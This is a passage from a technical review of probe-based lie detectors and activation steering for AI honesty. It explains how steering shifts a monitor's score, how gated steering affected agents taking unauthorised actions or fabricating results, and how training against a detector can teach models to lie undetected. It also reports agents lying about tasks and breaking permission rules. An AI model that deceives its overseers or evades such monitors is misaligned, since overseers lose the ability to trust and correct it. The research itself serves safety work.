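The fraction a/‖Δμ‖ is the same for every w, so a push as long as the mean difference moves any linear probe's score by that probe's entire gap. Replacing logistic regression with the discriminant, or any other linear method, doesn't help. The push leaves a probe's score unchanged only if w·Δμ is zero, which means the probe gives both classes the same average score. If the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, such a probe is no better than guessing.

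A low cosine between the probe and the mean difference doesn't protect the monitor either, because it shrinks the shift and the gap between the class averages by the same factor.

In the earlier example with two entries, the mean difference was (2, 0) and the best probe was (1, −0.8). The average scores of honest and deceptive reports were 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.6. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest reports, this monitor catches 84% of lies. Subtracting the mean difference lowers every score by 2, so deceptive reports score like unsteered honest ones. If the text stays the same, the monitor catches 1% of the lies.

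*Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's weights at a single layer changed the probe's score at that layer, but the change disappeared within a few layers and the model behaved as before. When the steering covered a range of layers, the change lasted until the output.

If the engineer steers every report with the same strength, lowering the threshold by the size of the shift restores the monitor. All scores move equally, so their ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the corrected score is w·h, the score before steering. The engineer can use it to detect that the model was heading towards a lie, but not to check whether the steering prevented it. The correction is harder when the steering strength varies. Sadeghi and Becker scale the steering vector with the length of the activation, so the shift differs from token to token.

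The calculation assumes that the probe and the steering vector come from the same examples and act at the same layer. If they come from different examples, w·v could be close to zero or have the opposite sign, which the engineer can check before steering. The lie forecaster and the honesty direction of Fayyazi and colleagues were almost perpendicular, so steering along one would barely change the score along the other. At later layers the calculation is more complicated, because the score reflects both the original push, which the residual stream carries forward, and each layer's response to it.

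Steering can also affect the monitor's accuracy by producing activations unlike those in the monitor's training data. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that linear probes could distinguish steered from unsteered activations, and did so more accurately as the steering became stronger. The steering in this test kept the activations' length constant, so the probes must have used the activations' direction. The company should therefore measure missed lies and false alarms again on steered reports.

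### Where the monitor can read instead

The simplest way to keep a steering vector from directly affecting a monitor is to place the monitor at an earlier layer. In a transformer, the activation at one layer depends only on earlier layers, at the same token and the tokens before it. Adding a steering vector at layer 20 therefore affects a monitor at layer 15 only through the text the model writes, which becomes part of its input.

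This remedy may make the monitor less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering can come well before the best layer for detection. Luikham's best probes read a layer after every steered layer, and they would have to move at least 17 layers earlier to avoid all effects of the steering.

The monitor could also read the last token of the prompt, with steering starting only at the next token. This needs no extra computation, but the score is then a prediction about a report the model hasn't written yet. Luikham's probes could hardly predict spontaneous lies from that token.

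Another possibility is to let the steered model finish its report and then run the unsteered model over the same text. The monitor can then use any layer, and its score depends on the report that the user will get. This requires a second pass through the model, although processing a finished text takes less time than generating it. The unsteered model is also, in effect, processing another model's text, so its activations may contain less information about an intention to deceive than the steered model's.

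Finally, the engineer can remove the part of the steering vector that moves the probe. If w and v both have length one, this leaves

v⊥ = v − (w·v)w

which is perpendicular to w, so the score at that layer stays the same. Suppose that v is the mean difference and that behaviour responds only to the part of a push along it. The share of the steering effect that remains is then 1 − cos²(w, v). At the cosines that Sadeghi and Becker found for the probe end of their comparison, 0.25 to 0.46, between 79% and 94% of the effect would remain. At 0.94, the average cosine between Herbster and colleagues' honesty probe and the mean difference in Llama, only 12% would remain. This remedy is therefore cheap if the two directions differ a lot, and impossible if the company uses one direction for both jobs.

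Removing that part also means that the push no longer changes the score at that layer, so the monitor may raise an alert about a report that steering has already made honest. The removal protects only one probe, because a push along v⊥ can still shift the score of a probe fitted to new labels or placed at a later layer.

With any of these arrangements, the company still has to compare some steered reports with the test logs. Even measures designed to evaluate steering can conflict. Bajwa and Poesio found that a measure of the model's perception could contradict a measure of its behaviour.

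### Steering only when a monitor raises an alert

A gate is a rule that applies steering only when a monitor's score passes a threshold. If the monitor reads the activation before steering begins, steering can't distort the score that triggered it.

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, built gates of this kind with two separate vectors. The condition vector c determines whether to steer, and the behaviour vector v makes the model refuse:

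h → h + f(h) × α × v

α is the steering strength, and f(h) is 1 or 0 depending on how closely the activation aligns with c. The condition vector comes from the activations at all tokens of harmful and harmless prompts. The behaviour vector comes from harmless instructions followed by the first part of either a refusal or a helpful answer, using only the activations from that first part. The gate checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the method adds the behaviour vector at every later token.

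The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. For four of the seven models, the table shows the share of requests each model refused without steering, with steering on every request, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful requests refused (none / always / gated) | Harmless requests refused (none / always / gated) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 46% / 100% / 91% | 0% / 96% / 2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19% / 98% / 83% | 1% / 92% / 2% |
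| Danube 3 | 46% / 77% / 70% | 1% / 46% / 2% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 81% / 84% / 87% | 3% / 81% / 3% |

Steering on every request made the models nearly useless for ordinary questions, and the gate prevented this. In six of the seven models, the gate lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 7 to 16 percentage points compared with steering on every request, mainly because the gate missed some of these requests.

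The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the gate may have responded partly to the collection rather than to harm. Harm probes can identify a collection from its punctuation alone. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues is less open to this objection because GPT-4o rewrote the same everyday prompts to involve one of five topics, such as hate speech or legal opinions. Gates built from these prompts could add or remove refusal for a single topic, or be combined into rules such as refusing both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. The thresholds don't carry over between models. Useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harm condition in Zephyr.

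### A gate for admitting ignorance

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether a gate could make models admit ignorance without losing correct answers. They steered along the mean difference towards "I don't know" on 4,000 trivia questions. Their probe read the last token of the prompt and flagged any question that scored above the 90th percentile for questions the model answered correctly.

They set two criteria for the gate in advance. It had to keep at least 80% of the additional admissions of ignorance on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again. It also had to cause at most half as many unnecessary admissions on questions the model had answered correctly. The changes below are in percentage points.

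| Model | Admissions on uncertain errors (always / gated) | Correct answers lost to admissions (always / gated) | Admissions on uncertain errors, weaker steering without a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44.4 / +28.9 | 7.5 / 2.5 | +24.9 |
| Qwen | +30.1 / +25.2 | 3.0 / 0.8 | +12.2 |
| Gemma | +18.3 / +17.4 | 0.8 / 0.6 | +15.0 |

Only Qwen passed. In Llama, the gate kept 65% of the benefit, and no other tested threshold met both conditions. In Gemma, the gate saved too few correct answers. However, constant steering had lost only five of 644, so a single question made the difference between passing and failing.

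The last column is a better guide to whether the gate is useful, because it shows what steering without a gate achieves when it is weak enough to lose only as many correct answers as gated steering does. The gate did better in all three models, and by a factor of two in Qwen. But the gate may not need a probe. A gate based on the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer passed the test in Llama and failed it in the other two models, so neither kind of gate was clearly better.

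### Gating an agent's actions

For a company whose model acts on its own, the most relevant gate is the one from Fayyazi and colleagues, which they tested on their tasks with authorised and unauthorised versions. The agent first writes its reasoning and proposed action without steering. A discriminant then scores the activation at the end of the reasoning. If the score is too high, the system discards the turn before the action runs and has the agent write it again with steering. The monitor therefore always scores an unsteered draft, but the agent has to write each flagged turn twice.

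Fayyazi and colleagues trained the discriminant to distinguish forbidden actions from the same actions when authorised, so that it couldn't simply flag risky kinds of action. They set the threshold to flag 10% of authorised critical actions in their development data. They derived the steering vector separately, by comparing turns that broke the rule with turns that didn't, sampled from the same starting point.

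The next table shows the results for the turn in which the agent decides whether to act. Authorised progress is the share of authorised-version turns in which the agent does the permitted work or asks for approval.

| Model | Violations (none / gated) | Authorised progress (none / always / gated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.41 / 0.055 | 0.89 / 0.585 / 0.815 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.266 / 0.043 | 0.84 / 0.35 / 0.80 |
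| gpt-oss | 0.685 / 0.51 | 0.805 / 0.80 / 0.785 |
| Muse | 0.175 / 0.095 | 0.94 / 0.89 / 0.95 |

Constant steering stopped much of the permitted work in Gemma-4 and Qwen3.8, and the gate restored most of it. In gpt-oss and Muse, constant steering did little harm, so there was less for a gate to restore.

Many of the violations that steering prevented happened later anyway. When Fayyazi and colleagues let the agents continue, 70% of the prevented violations in Gemma-4 happened within the next six turns. The share was 59% to 65% in Qwen3.8 and Muse, and 16% in gpt-oss. Steering had changed one turn, but the agent still had the same task and the same reasons to break the rule. A test that ended after that turn would have greatly overstated the benefit.

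Checking every action worked better. In Gemma-4, it cut the share of episodes with a violation from 0.68 to 0.15, but repeated false alarms lowered the share of authorised tasks completed from 1.00 to 0.94. Fayyazi and colleagues then steered only at the first alert in an episode and sent later alerts to an approver. This cut Gemma-4's violation rate from 0.70 to 0.09, and the agent completed every authorised task. The approver was a simulation that knew the correct permission rule, so a human approver would probably make more mistakes.

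A language model that read the agent's reasoning worked about as well as the probe at gating the deciding turn. But it took 33 seconds per action, while the probe took less than a tenth of a second. The company could therefore check every action with a probe and use slower methods only for those the probe flags.

The same work shows that a monitor and a steering vector may need updating at different times. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools, the original probe did not flag the attacks. The agents mistook the instructions for the user's, so they showed no sign of knowingly breaking a rule. Fayyazi and colleagues refitted the probe on 29 tasks, left the steering unchanged, and tested the gate on 68 new tasks. The attack success rate fell from 11.7% to 5.7% in Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% in gpt-oss.

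### Steering honest reports by mistake

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, used a lie detector to decide when to steer an agent towards honesty. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, worked on tasks it couldn't complete properly, for instance because a tool was broken or a file was missing. It could either admit this or invent a result. Before it did either, a nonlinear detector compared its activations with stored examples from honest and deceptive runs. If the detector predicted deception, the system added the mean difference, averaged over five types of task, to the activations at every layer.

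In a test set of 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50% to 71.6%. The detector flagged 264 runs:

| Outcome without steering | Flagged | Honest with steering | Deceptive with steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Steering corrected more than half of the flagged lies, but 13 of the 48 agents that would have been honest without it became deceptive. The main results don't include a random steering vector for comparison, so some of the changes, both to honesty and to deception, may come from disturbing the model rather than from the specific vector used.

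These 13 cases matter more when lies are rare. If 50 of the company's 1,000 reports were lies and all the rates stayed the same, the gate would remove about 26 lies and create about 49, raising the total from 50 to about 74. The gate would reduce lying only if more than about 9% of reports were already lies. This estimate is rough because it depends on 13 cases, and a stricter threshold would steer fewer honest reports. Still, a company should test a gate on a realistic mix of reports before using it.

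Li and colleagues also found that steering moved the activations towards those of honest runs, and they count this as evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But adding the mean difference between honest and deceptive runs would move the activations that way even if every agent still lied, so only the changed outcomes are evidence of an effect on behaviour.

### Training with a lie detector

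The company might instead want to use its monitor to train the model to be honest without steering. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests when this works.

Researchers built 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer, and trained a logistic regression probe on 5% of them. The probe then helped to label the rest. Simulated raters preferred a lie to the truth 73% of the time if the probe missed the lie, but only 12% of the time if the probe caught it. The model's best strategy was therefore still to lie without being caught.

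The result depended on three conditions:

- **The detector's sensitivity.** With a training method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers and learns from their relative scores, models lied in more than 85% of answers if the probe had caught less than about 70% of the lies. With a sufficiently sensitive probe, they became mostly honest. Few undetected lies were then left in the data, so training had little from which to learn what they looked like.
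- **The freedom to explore.** DPO, a method that learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the share of lies below 25% at realistic sensitivities. The model never tried out its own lies during training, so it had less chance to find ones that worked.
- **The penalty for change.** A penalty for departing from an honest starting model also helped. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, strengthening it lowered the share of lies from 95% to as little as 25% with a probe that caught about 68%.

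These results show that training with a detector doesn't always teach evasion, but they cover a fairly favourable case. The probe always used the original model's activations, even when it scored the trained models' answers, so the trained models could evade it only by changing their wording. If the probe had used the trained models' activations, those models might also have learned to lie while producing activations that the probe would classify as honest.

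Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping additional monitors out of training, because a monitor's alerts become ambiguous once a model is trained against it. Suppose that 100 of the company's 1,000 reports are lies and its monitor catches 80. After training that rewards low monitor scores, the monitor catches only 4. The model may now lie in just 5 reports, or it may still lie in 100 but in ways the monitor usually misses. Training rewards both outcomes, and both can produce the same number of alerts. A monitor kept out of training can distinguish them because the training did not directly favour lies that it misses.

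A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Probes fitted to the same examples may well miss the same lies, so the second monitor should use other examples or check the reports against the test logs. The company also has to avoid accidentally selecting models that evade the second monitor. If an engineer trains ten models and keeps the one with the fewest alerts from that monitor, the monitor has become part of the training. Choosing the steering strength that gives the lowest score is a similar mistake, because pushing harder along the mean difference always lowers the score at that layer, whatever the model writes.

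## What do mistakes in weak labels do to each direction?

If a supervisor's mistakes depend only on whether a report is honest, the mean difference and the discriminant both keep their direction, but estimating them takes more data. Mistakes that follow another feature, such as tone, turn both directions towards that feature. If the feature is prominent, it turns the mean difference more than the discriminant, so the discriminant can be the better steering direction. That reversal comes from a constructed example, because few experiments have built steering vectors from faulty labels.

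### Errors that depend only on the true class

Suppose the hurried engineer sorts past reports into a deceptive pile and an honest pile. Let a be the share of the deceptive pile that is really honest, and b the share of the honest pile that is really deceptive. Suppose also that the lies the engineer misses look, on average, like all other lies, and that the same goes for honest reports. The deceptive pile then has an average activation of (1 − a)μ₁ + aμ₀ and the honest pile has (1 − b)μ₀ + bμ₁. Subtracting the second from the first gives

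(1 − a − b)(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1 − a − b)Δμ

The result is shorter than the true mean difference but points the same way, as long as a + b is below 1. If a + b is above 1, the labels are worse than guessing and the direction reverses.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the mean difference is half as long as it would be with correct labels. The random error in the two averages stays about the same, so it is twice as large relative to that difference. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so the engineer needs about four times as many reports for the same precision.

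The mistakes also change the within-class covariance, which the discriminant uses. Each pile now contains reports from both classes, which adds variation along Δμ. The covariance becomes Σ_W + cΔμΔμᵀ, where c depends on a, b and the sizes of the piles. The covariance of both classes together has the same form and, as shown earlier, maps the discriminant to a multiple of Δμ. The new matrix does too, so its inverse maps Δμ to a multiple of the original discriminant, and the discriminant's direction doesn't change. The same argument works with λI added to Σ_W, so it also covers the compromises between the discriminant and the mean difference. Errors of this kind therefore give the company no reason to prefer one of these directions to another.

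The shares a and b can be much larger than the engineer's error rates. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are lies, and the engineer misses 20% of the lies and wrongly flags 10% of the honest reports. The engineer labels 89% of the reports correctly, but the deceptive pile holds 80 lies and 90 honest reports, so a is 90/170, or 0.53. The honest pile holds 20 lies among 830 reports, so b is 0.02. The mean difference shrinks to 45% of its original length, so steering by a multiple of it pushes less than half as hard as intended. Scaling the vector to length one avoids this.

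The monitor's threshold needs more care than its direction. If the engineer sets it so that 1% of the honest pile, or about eight reports, scores above it, all eight could be lies the engineer missed. The threshold would then be too high, and the monitor would miss lies it could have caught.

### How labels enter a probe

Patrini, Nielsen and colleagues (2016), in *Loss factorization, weakly supervised learning and label noise robustness*, showed that many classifiers learn from their labels through a single vector. Let y be +1 for a deceptive report and −1 for an honest one, and let s = w·h be the score. The loss that logistic regression minimises splits into two parts:

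log(1 + e^(−ys)) = ½[log(1 + e^(−s)) + log(1 + e^s)] − ½ys

The part in brackets is the same for either label. Averaged over all the reports, the last term is −½w·m, where m is the average of yh. Patrini and colleagues call m the mean operator. If the activations average to zero, m is a multiple of the mean difference.

A logistic probe therefore takes the same information from the labels as the mean difference does, plus the overall share of positive labels if the probe has a constant term. Everything else that shapes the probe's direction comes from the activations, so the engineer's labeling mistakes can affect that direction only by changing this information.

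Random errors shrink m but don't change the part in brackets, so the balance between them changes. If the activations in each class are Gaussian with the same covariance, this doesn't change the probe's direction, given enough data. After the change of coordinates that equalises the variance, the classes differ along only one axis, and the other axes contain no information about the engineer's labels either.

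Label errors can do more harm on other data. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, recall their 2010 proof that for any rate of random errors, logistic regression fails on some data set of three points. A line can separate the points perfectly, but the classifier trained on the noisy labels gets half of the cases wrong.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed a loss that avoids this failure. Their "unhinged" loss is 1 − ys, so the score appears only together with the label. With a limit on the length of w, the best w points along m itself, and flipping labels at random with the same probability in both classes only shortens m. On a three-point data set of the kind Long and Servedio used, they compared it with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. With 20% of labels flipped, the hinge loss gave an average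 error of 21%, and with 40% flipped, 42%. The unhinged loss made no errors in either case.

van Rooyen and colleagues also proved that a strong penalty on the length of w makes other common classifiers approach the same solution. The penalty that can pull an honesty probe towards the mean difference therefore also gives it some protection against random label errors.

A classifier that is robust to noise can still be inaccurate. Long and Servedio constructed another three-point data set on which a classifier trained with the unhinged loss gets half of the cases wrong even when every label is correct. Noise does no further harm because the classifier is already no better than guessing. Neither of their examples allows a constant term, and every point in them has the same true label, so an ordinary probe with a constant would classify them all correctly. The examples show that these failures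 are possible but give little evidence of how often they happen with real activations.

An engineer who knows the error rates can also correct m directly. If p₊ and p₋ are the shares of truly positive and truly negative examples with wrong labels, Patrini and colleagues replace each label y with

(y − p₋ + p₊) / (1 − p₋ − p₊)

On average, this correction restores the correct m. In tests on eight small data sets with 49% of the positive labels and 20% of the negative ones flipped, it lowered the error from 45% to 20% on one data set and from 54% to 25% on another, but made no difference on a third. When few labels were wrong, it usually changed little.

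### Errors that follow a feature

The engineer's mistakes probably aren't random, because fluent lies are easier to miss than clumsy ones. Let y now be 1 or 0 for the true label, and let e be the engineer's label minus the true one. For labels of 0 and 1, the mean difference equals the covariance between the activation and the label, divided by the variance of the label. The engineer's labels therefore give

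[π(1 − π)Δμ + Cov(h, e)] / [q(1 − q)]

where π is the true share of positive reports and q is the share the engineer labels positive. If the errors depend only on the true class, Cov(h, e) lies along Δμ and we get the earlier result. If they follow tone, it points partly towards tone. Collecting more reports won't help, because the extra term is part of the average itself.

Suppose the engineer judges 70% of reports by whether they are true and the other 30% by whether their tone is agreeable. Half of the reports are true and half are agreeable, independently of each other. Judging by tone gives the right answer half the time, so the engineer is 85% accurate overall. Truth raises the first entry of the activation by 1, an agreeable tone raises the second by 3, and each entry has random noise with variance 0.25.

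In the honest pile, 85% of the reports are true and 65% are agreeable. In the deceptive pile, 15% are true and 35% are agreeable. The mean difference between the piles is therefore 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 in the first entry and 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 in the second. It is tilted 52 degrees away from truth, so it points more towards tone than truth.

Dividing each entry by its variance gives the discriminant. A feature that is present half of the time has a variance of a quarter of its squared size, so the variances are 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the first entry and 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 for the second. These variances are calculated over both piles together, which gives the same direction as using the within-class variances. The result is (1.4, 0.36), which is tilted by only 14 degrees.

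With correct labels, both methods would find the truth direction exactly. The next table compares the three directions. The last column shows how much steering changes the tone when the push is large enough to cover the whole gap in truth. This change is given as a share of the gap in tone between blunt and agreeable reports.

| Direction | Tilt towards tone | AUROC for truth | Unwanted change in tone |
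|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, correct labels | 0° | 0.92 | 0 |
| Mean difference, engineer's labels | 52° | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Discriminant, engineer's labels | 14° | 0.86 | 0.09 |

If the honesty of the model's text depends only on the first entry, a push of length one along the discriminant has 97% of the best possible effect, compared with 61% for the same push along the mean difference. The discriminant is therefore better here for both monitoring and steering. For truthfulness in Llama and Qwen, however, Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference steered much better.

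The more a confound varies, the less weight the discriminant gives it, as in the earlier example with report length. In the table below, the only thing that changes is how strongly tone appears in the activations.

| Rise in the second entry from an agreeable tone | Tilt of the mean difference | Tilt of the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12° | 19° |
| 1 | 23° | 23° |
| 3 | 52° | 14° |
| 10 | 77° | 5° |

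Compromise directions lose some of the protection against prominent confounds. At λ = 10τ, which worked well for truthfulness in Llama, the tilt in the main example is 48 degrees, almost as large as for the mean difference. The loss may be smaller in a real model, because τ is an average over thousands of entries and a prominent feature could far exceed that average.

The example also assumes that truth and tone lie along perpendicular axes and that the later layers use only the truth axis. It shows that the mean difference, which is usually preferred for steering, can be the worse choice when labels are faulty, but we don't know how often this happens.

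A classifier that isn't limited to one direction can tolerate more label errors. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves that, when errors depend on the example, the result depends on whether the most common label for each kind of example is right. If the engineer recognises 60% of fluent lies, a flexible classifier with enough data can learn to flag them all, but if the engineer recognises only 40%, it learns to call them honest, and more data reinforces the mistake. Where the most common label is right, training as if every label were correct is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case.

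In the tone example, the engineer labels 70% of agreeable lies and 70% of blunt truths correctly. A flexible classifier would therefore learn to classify mostly by truth, although the mean difference from the same labels points mostly towards tone. But linear classifiers don't always do badly with such errors. Zhu and colleagues trained one on the features of a pretrained image model, ignored the mistakes in the labels, and got the best results at the time on CIFAR-N, a set of pictures that people had labelled imperfectly.

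### Linear probes trained on weak labels

In 2023, Burns and colleagues compared random and systematic errors, using activations from a model in the GPT-4 family on science questions. Their weak supervisor was a probe given only the first k entries of each activation. The student was a probe given all the entries, so it could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly.

The student was hardly more accurate than its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When Burns and colleagues replaced the supervisor's mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that saw 300 entries, the student ended up about as accurate as the original labels. The random mistakes averaged out but the systematic ones remained, as the two formulas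 above predict.

The mistakes of a real weak model seem to fall between these extremes. In one experiment, AlexNet, an early image classifier, supplied labels that were 56.6% correct. A probe trained on these labels, using the features of a much stronger model, reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for a probe trained on correct labels.

A very prominent clue to the supervisor's opinion can remove almost all of the benefit. Burns and colleagues trained all of a strong model's weights on a weak model's labels. This normally closed about 20% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, but it closed only 0.2% when each prompt included a sentence giving the weak model's answer. The company should therefore remove the engineer's comments from the reports before it reads the activations.

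These experiments measured classification only. Burns and colleagues didn't steer with any of the directions.

### Steering vectors from faulty examples

The most direct test for steering is *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (March 2026). Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues computed mean differences for six behaviours, such as power seeking, in three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They corrupted part of the 800 training pairs for each behaviour and measured how far the resulting vector still shifted the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

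Randomly swapping the two labels in up to about 20% of the pairs did little harm. Beyond that, steering became much weaker for most behaviours. The vector's direction barely changed, but its length fell sharply. The formula for random errors predicts this shrinkage, since swapping a share p of the pairs multiplies the vector by 1 − 2p, which is 0.6 at 20% and 0.2 at 40%. Anderson and colleagues kept the steering strength that had worked best with correct data, and they note that adjusting it would remove almost all the damage.

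Replacing pairs with examples of a different behaviour did change the vector's direction. One test with a Llama model mixed examples of resisting correction into data about coordinating with other AIs, two behaviours whose vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions. The resulting vector steered the model less strongly towards coordination and made it more inclined to resist correction. In the two larger models, this mixture weakened the intended effect without adding the other one. When the two behaviours had similar vectors, the changes were smaller, and the intended effect sometimes grew.

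Anderson and colleagues conclude that steering tolerates corruption of 10% to 20% of the data. The engineer in the tone example mislabels only 15% of the reports, yet the mean difference tilts by 52 degrees. The tolerance they found for swapped labels applies to random swaps, so the company can't rely on it when the mistakes correlate with a feature.

A method by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to examples far from the average, could repair much of the damage. It restored most of the lost length after random swaps. But when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one, the method sometimes discarded the correct examples instead.

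The same problem would arise in the tone example. Apart from random noise, the agreeable lies in the honest pile are 1.35 units from that pile's average, while the blunt but honest reports are 1.96 units away. A method that gives less weight to distant examples would therefore down-weight these correctly labelled reports more than the mislabelled lies.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) provides less direct evidence. It uses a classifier to set the steering strength, and it tested the effect of adding noise to the classifier's training activations. With enough noise, the classifier predicted about 0.5 for everything, so the method became ordinary steering at half strength. That failure is fairly harmless, but a classifier trained on labels with systematic errors could be confidently wrong.

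Luikham's vectors from spontaneous lies are closer to the company's case because an imperfect AI judge supplied the labels. They still reduced deception, but Luikham had no version with better labels for comparison. Neither Luikham nor Anderson and colleagues steered with a discriminant, so the reversal in the tone example remains untested in a language model.

Even correct labels can produce a misleading vector if they coincide with a property other than the one they are meant to mark. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied models that almost never recognised contradictions, such as the claim that Alice is married to herself. They computed a vector by subtracting the average activation for failures from the average for successes. On contradictions, a success nearly always meant that the model had answered "contradiction",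 so the vector could represent that word instead of better reasoning.

Steering raised accuracy on the contradictions to 100%. But when Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector to logical rules that a small Llama model already handled correctly, the model's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because it predicted contradictions where there were none. The covariance correction can't fix a confound this complete, because it works only if the feature varies separately from the label.

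The company could run the same check by steering the model on days when the model ran every test successfully. If steering makes the model report omissions that never happened, training has produced a vector that causes confessions, whether or not the labels were right.

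## What should weak labels be used to optimize?

Weak labels are better for proposing directions than for choosing between them. If the company picks the direction that agrees best with the hurried engineer's labels, it also selects for the engineer's mistakes. It could instead compute several directions from those labels, then use a small set of carefully checked reports to choose one for monitoring and one for steering. This procedure is inferred from separate experiments and has not been tested. The most laborious part is checking the reports that the steered model writes.

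### Five things to optimize

| Objective | What it rewards | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the weak labels | Predicting the engineer's verdict | The engineer's mistakes |
| Accuracy on trusted labels | Predicting the truth on reports like the checked ones | Other kinds of lie |
| Accuracy on unseen kinds of lie | Features that different lies share | A useless alert threshold |
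| Lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate | Scoring lies above nearly all honest reports | Any effect on behaviour |
| Behaviour change at a fixed side effect | Pushes that make reports more honest | Poor detection |

The first two objectives can conflict directly. Burns and colleagues measure success with the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

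The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. In the AlexNet experiment, the PGR was (64.2 − 56.6)/(74.9 − 56.6), or 42%. A student that agrees with its supervisor on every example has the same accuracy as the supervisor, so its PGR is zero.

Agreement with the weak labels is also a poor guide to when to stop training. On language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 10 percentage points higher than stopping when agreement peaked. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, but did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small.

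### How two directions can swap places

The next table uses the earlier example of the engineer who judges 70% of reports by their truth and 30% by their tone. It compares the direction that represents only truth with the discriminant computed from the engineer's labels, which gives tone some weight.

| AUROC measured on | Truth direction | Discriminant from the engineer's labels |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's labels | 0.79 | 0.83 |
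| Correct labels | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Correct labels, only agreeable lies and blunt honest reports | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The discriminant is the better monitor when judged by the engineer's labels, but it is worse at detecting lies, and much worse on the reports that the engineer also finds hardest.

Two tests can also rank a pair of monitors differently when both use correct labels. Suppose monitor A scores lies two standard deviations above honest reports on average. Monitor B scores half of the lies above every honest report but can't distinguish the other half from honest reports. A has an AUROC of 0.92 and B has 0.75. But if the company can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of honest reports, A catches 37% of lies and B catches about 50%.

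For steering, suppose again that half of the reports are true and half are agreeable. One vector makes every report agreeable but corrects no lies, and it raises the engineer's approval rate from 50% to 65%. Another vector corrects a fifth of the lies without changing the tone, and it raises the approval rate to only 57%. An engineer who picks the vector with the higher approval rate would therefore pick the first, which doesn't make the reports more honest.

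### Examples that leave the label ambiguous

If an engineer labels only reports that are easy to check, the model may be honest in nearly all of them. Whether the tests passed would then nearly always match whether the model is about to write that they passed, so a probe trained on those reports could learn to detect either one.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) studied this problem with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards for playing well lied on every rival test trial. At the last layer, a probe for the true bit trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.

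The first probe therefore ranked almost every pair backwards. This would be expected if it had learned the right move in the game, which is always the opposite of the truth on rival trials. The information about the true bit was still there, but someone who saw only the low AUROC could wrongly conclude that training had erased it.

Testing on more honest cases would not have revealed the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both classified new ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. The company therefore needs some confirmed lies to choose a monitor, no matter how many honest reports it has.

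The game is easier than real lie detection because the prompt contains the bit, so a probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. But the ambiguity comes from the labels, so it would arise in any data set where the model always tells the truth.

### Different lies need different examples

Even when probes are trained on examples of lies, their performance depends on the choice of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on pairs like Bajwa and Poesio's, varying the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares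 depend on the options tested, which included only three layers in Gemma.

Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten sets of more realistic lies:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | 0.689 |
| Single probe chosen for its average performance | 0.721 |
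| Best probe for each test set | 0.797 |

The gain was largest for factual questions from MASK, where the standard probe did worse than guessing (0.374) and the probe for lying under pressure reached 0.697. In one question, the model played a spokesperson for Boeing and truthfully admitted a problem. The standard probe flagged the admission as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied.

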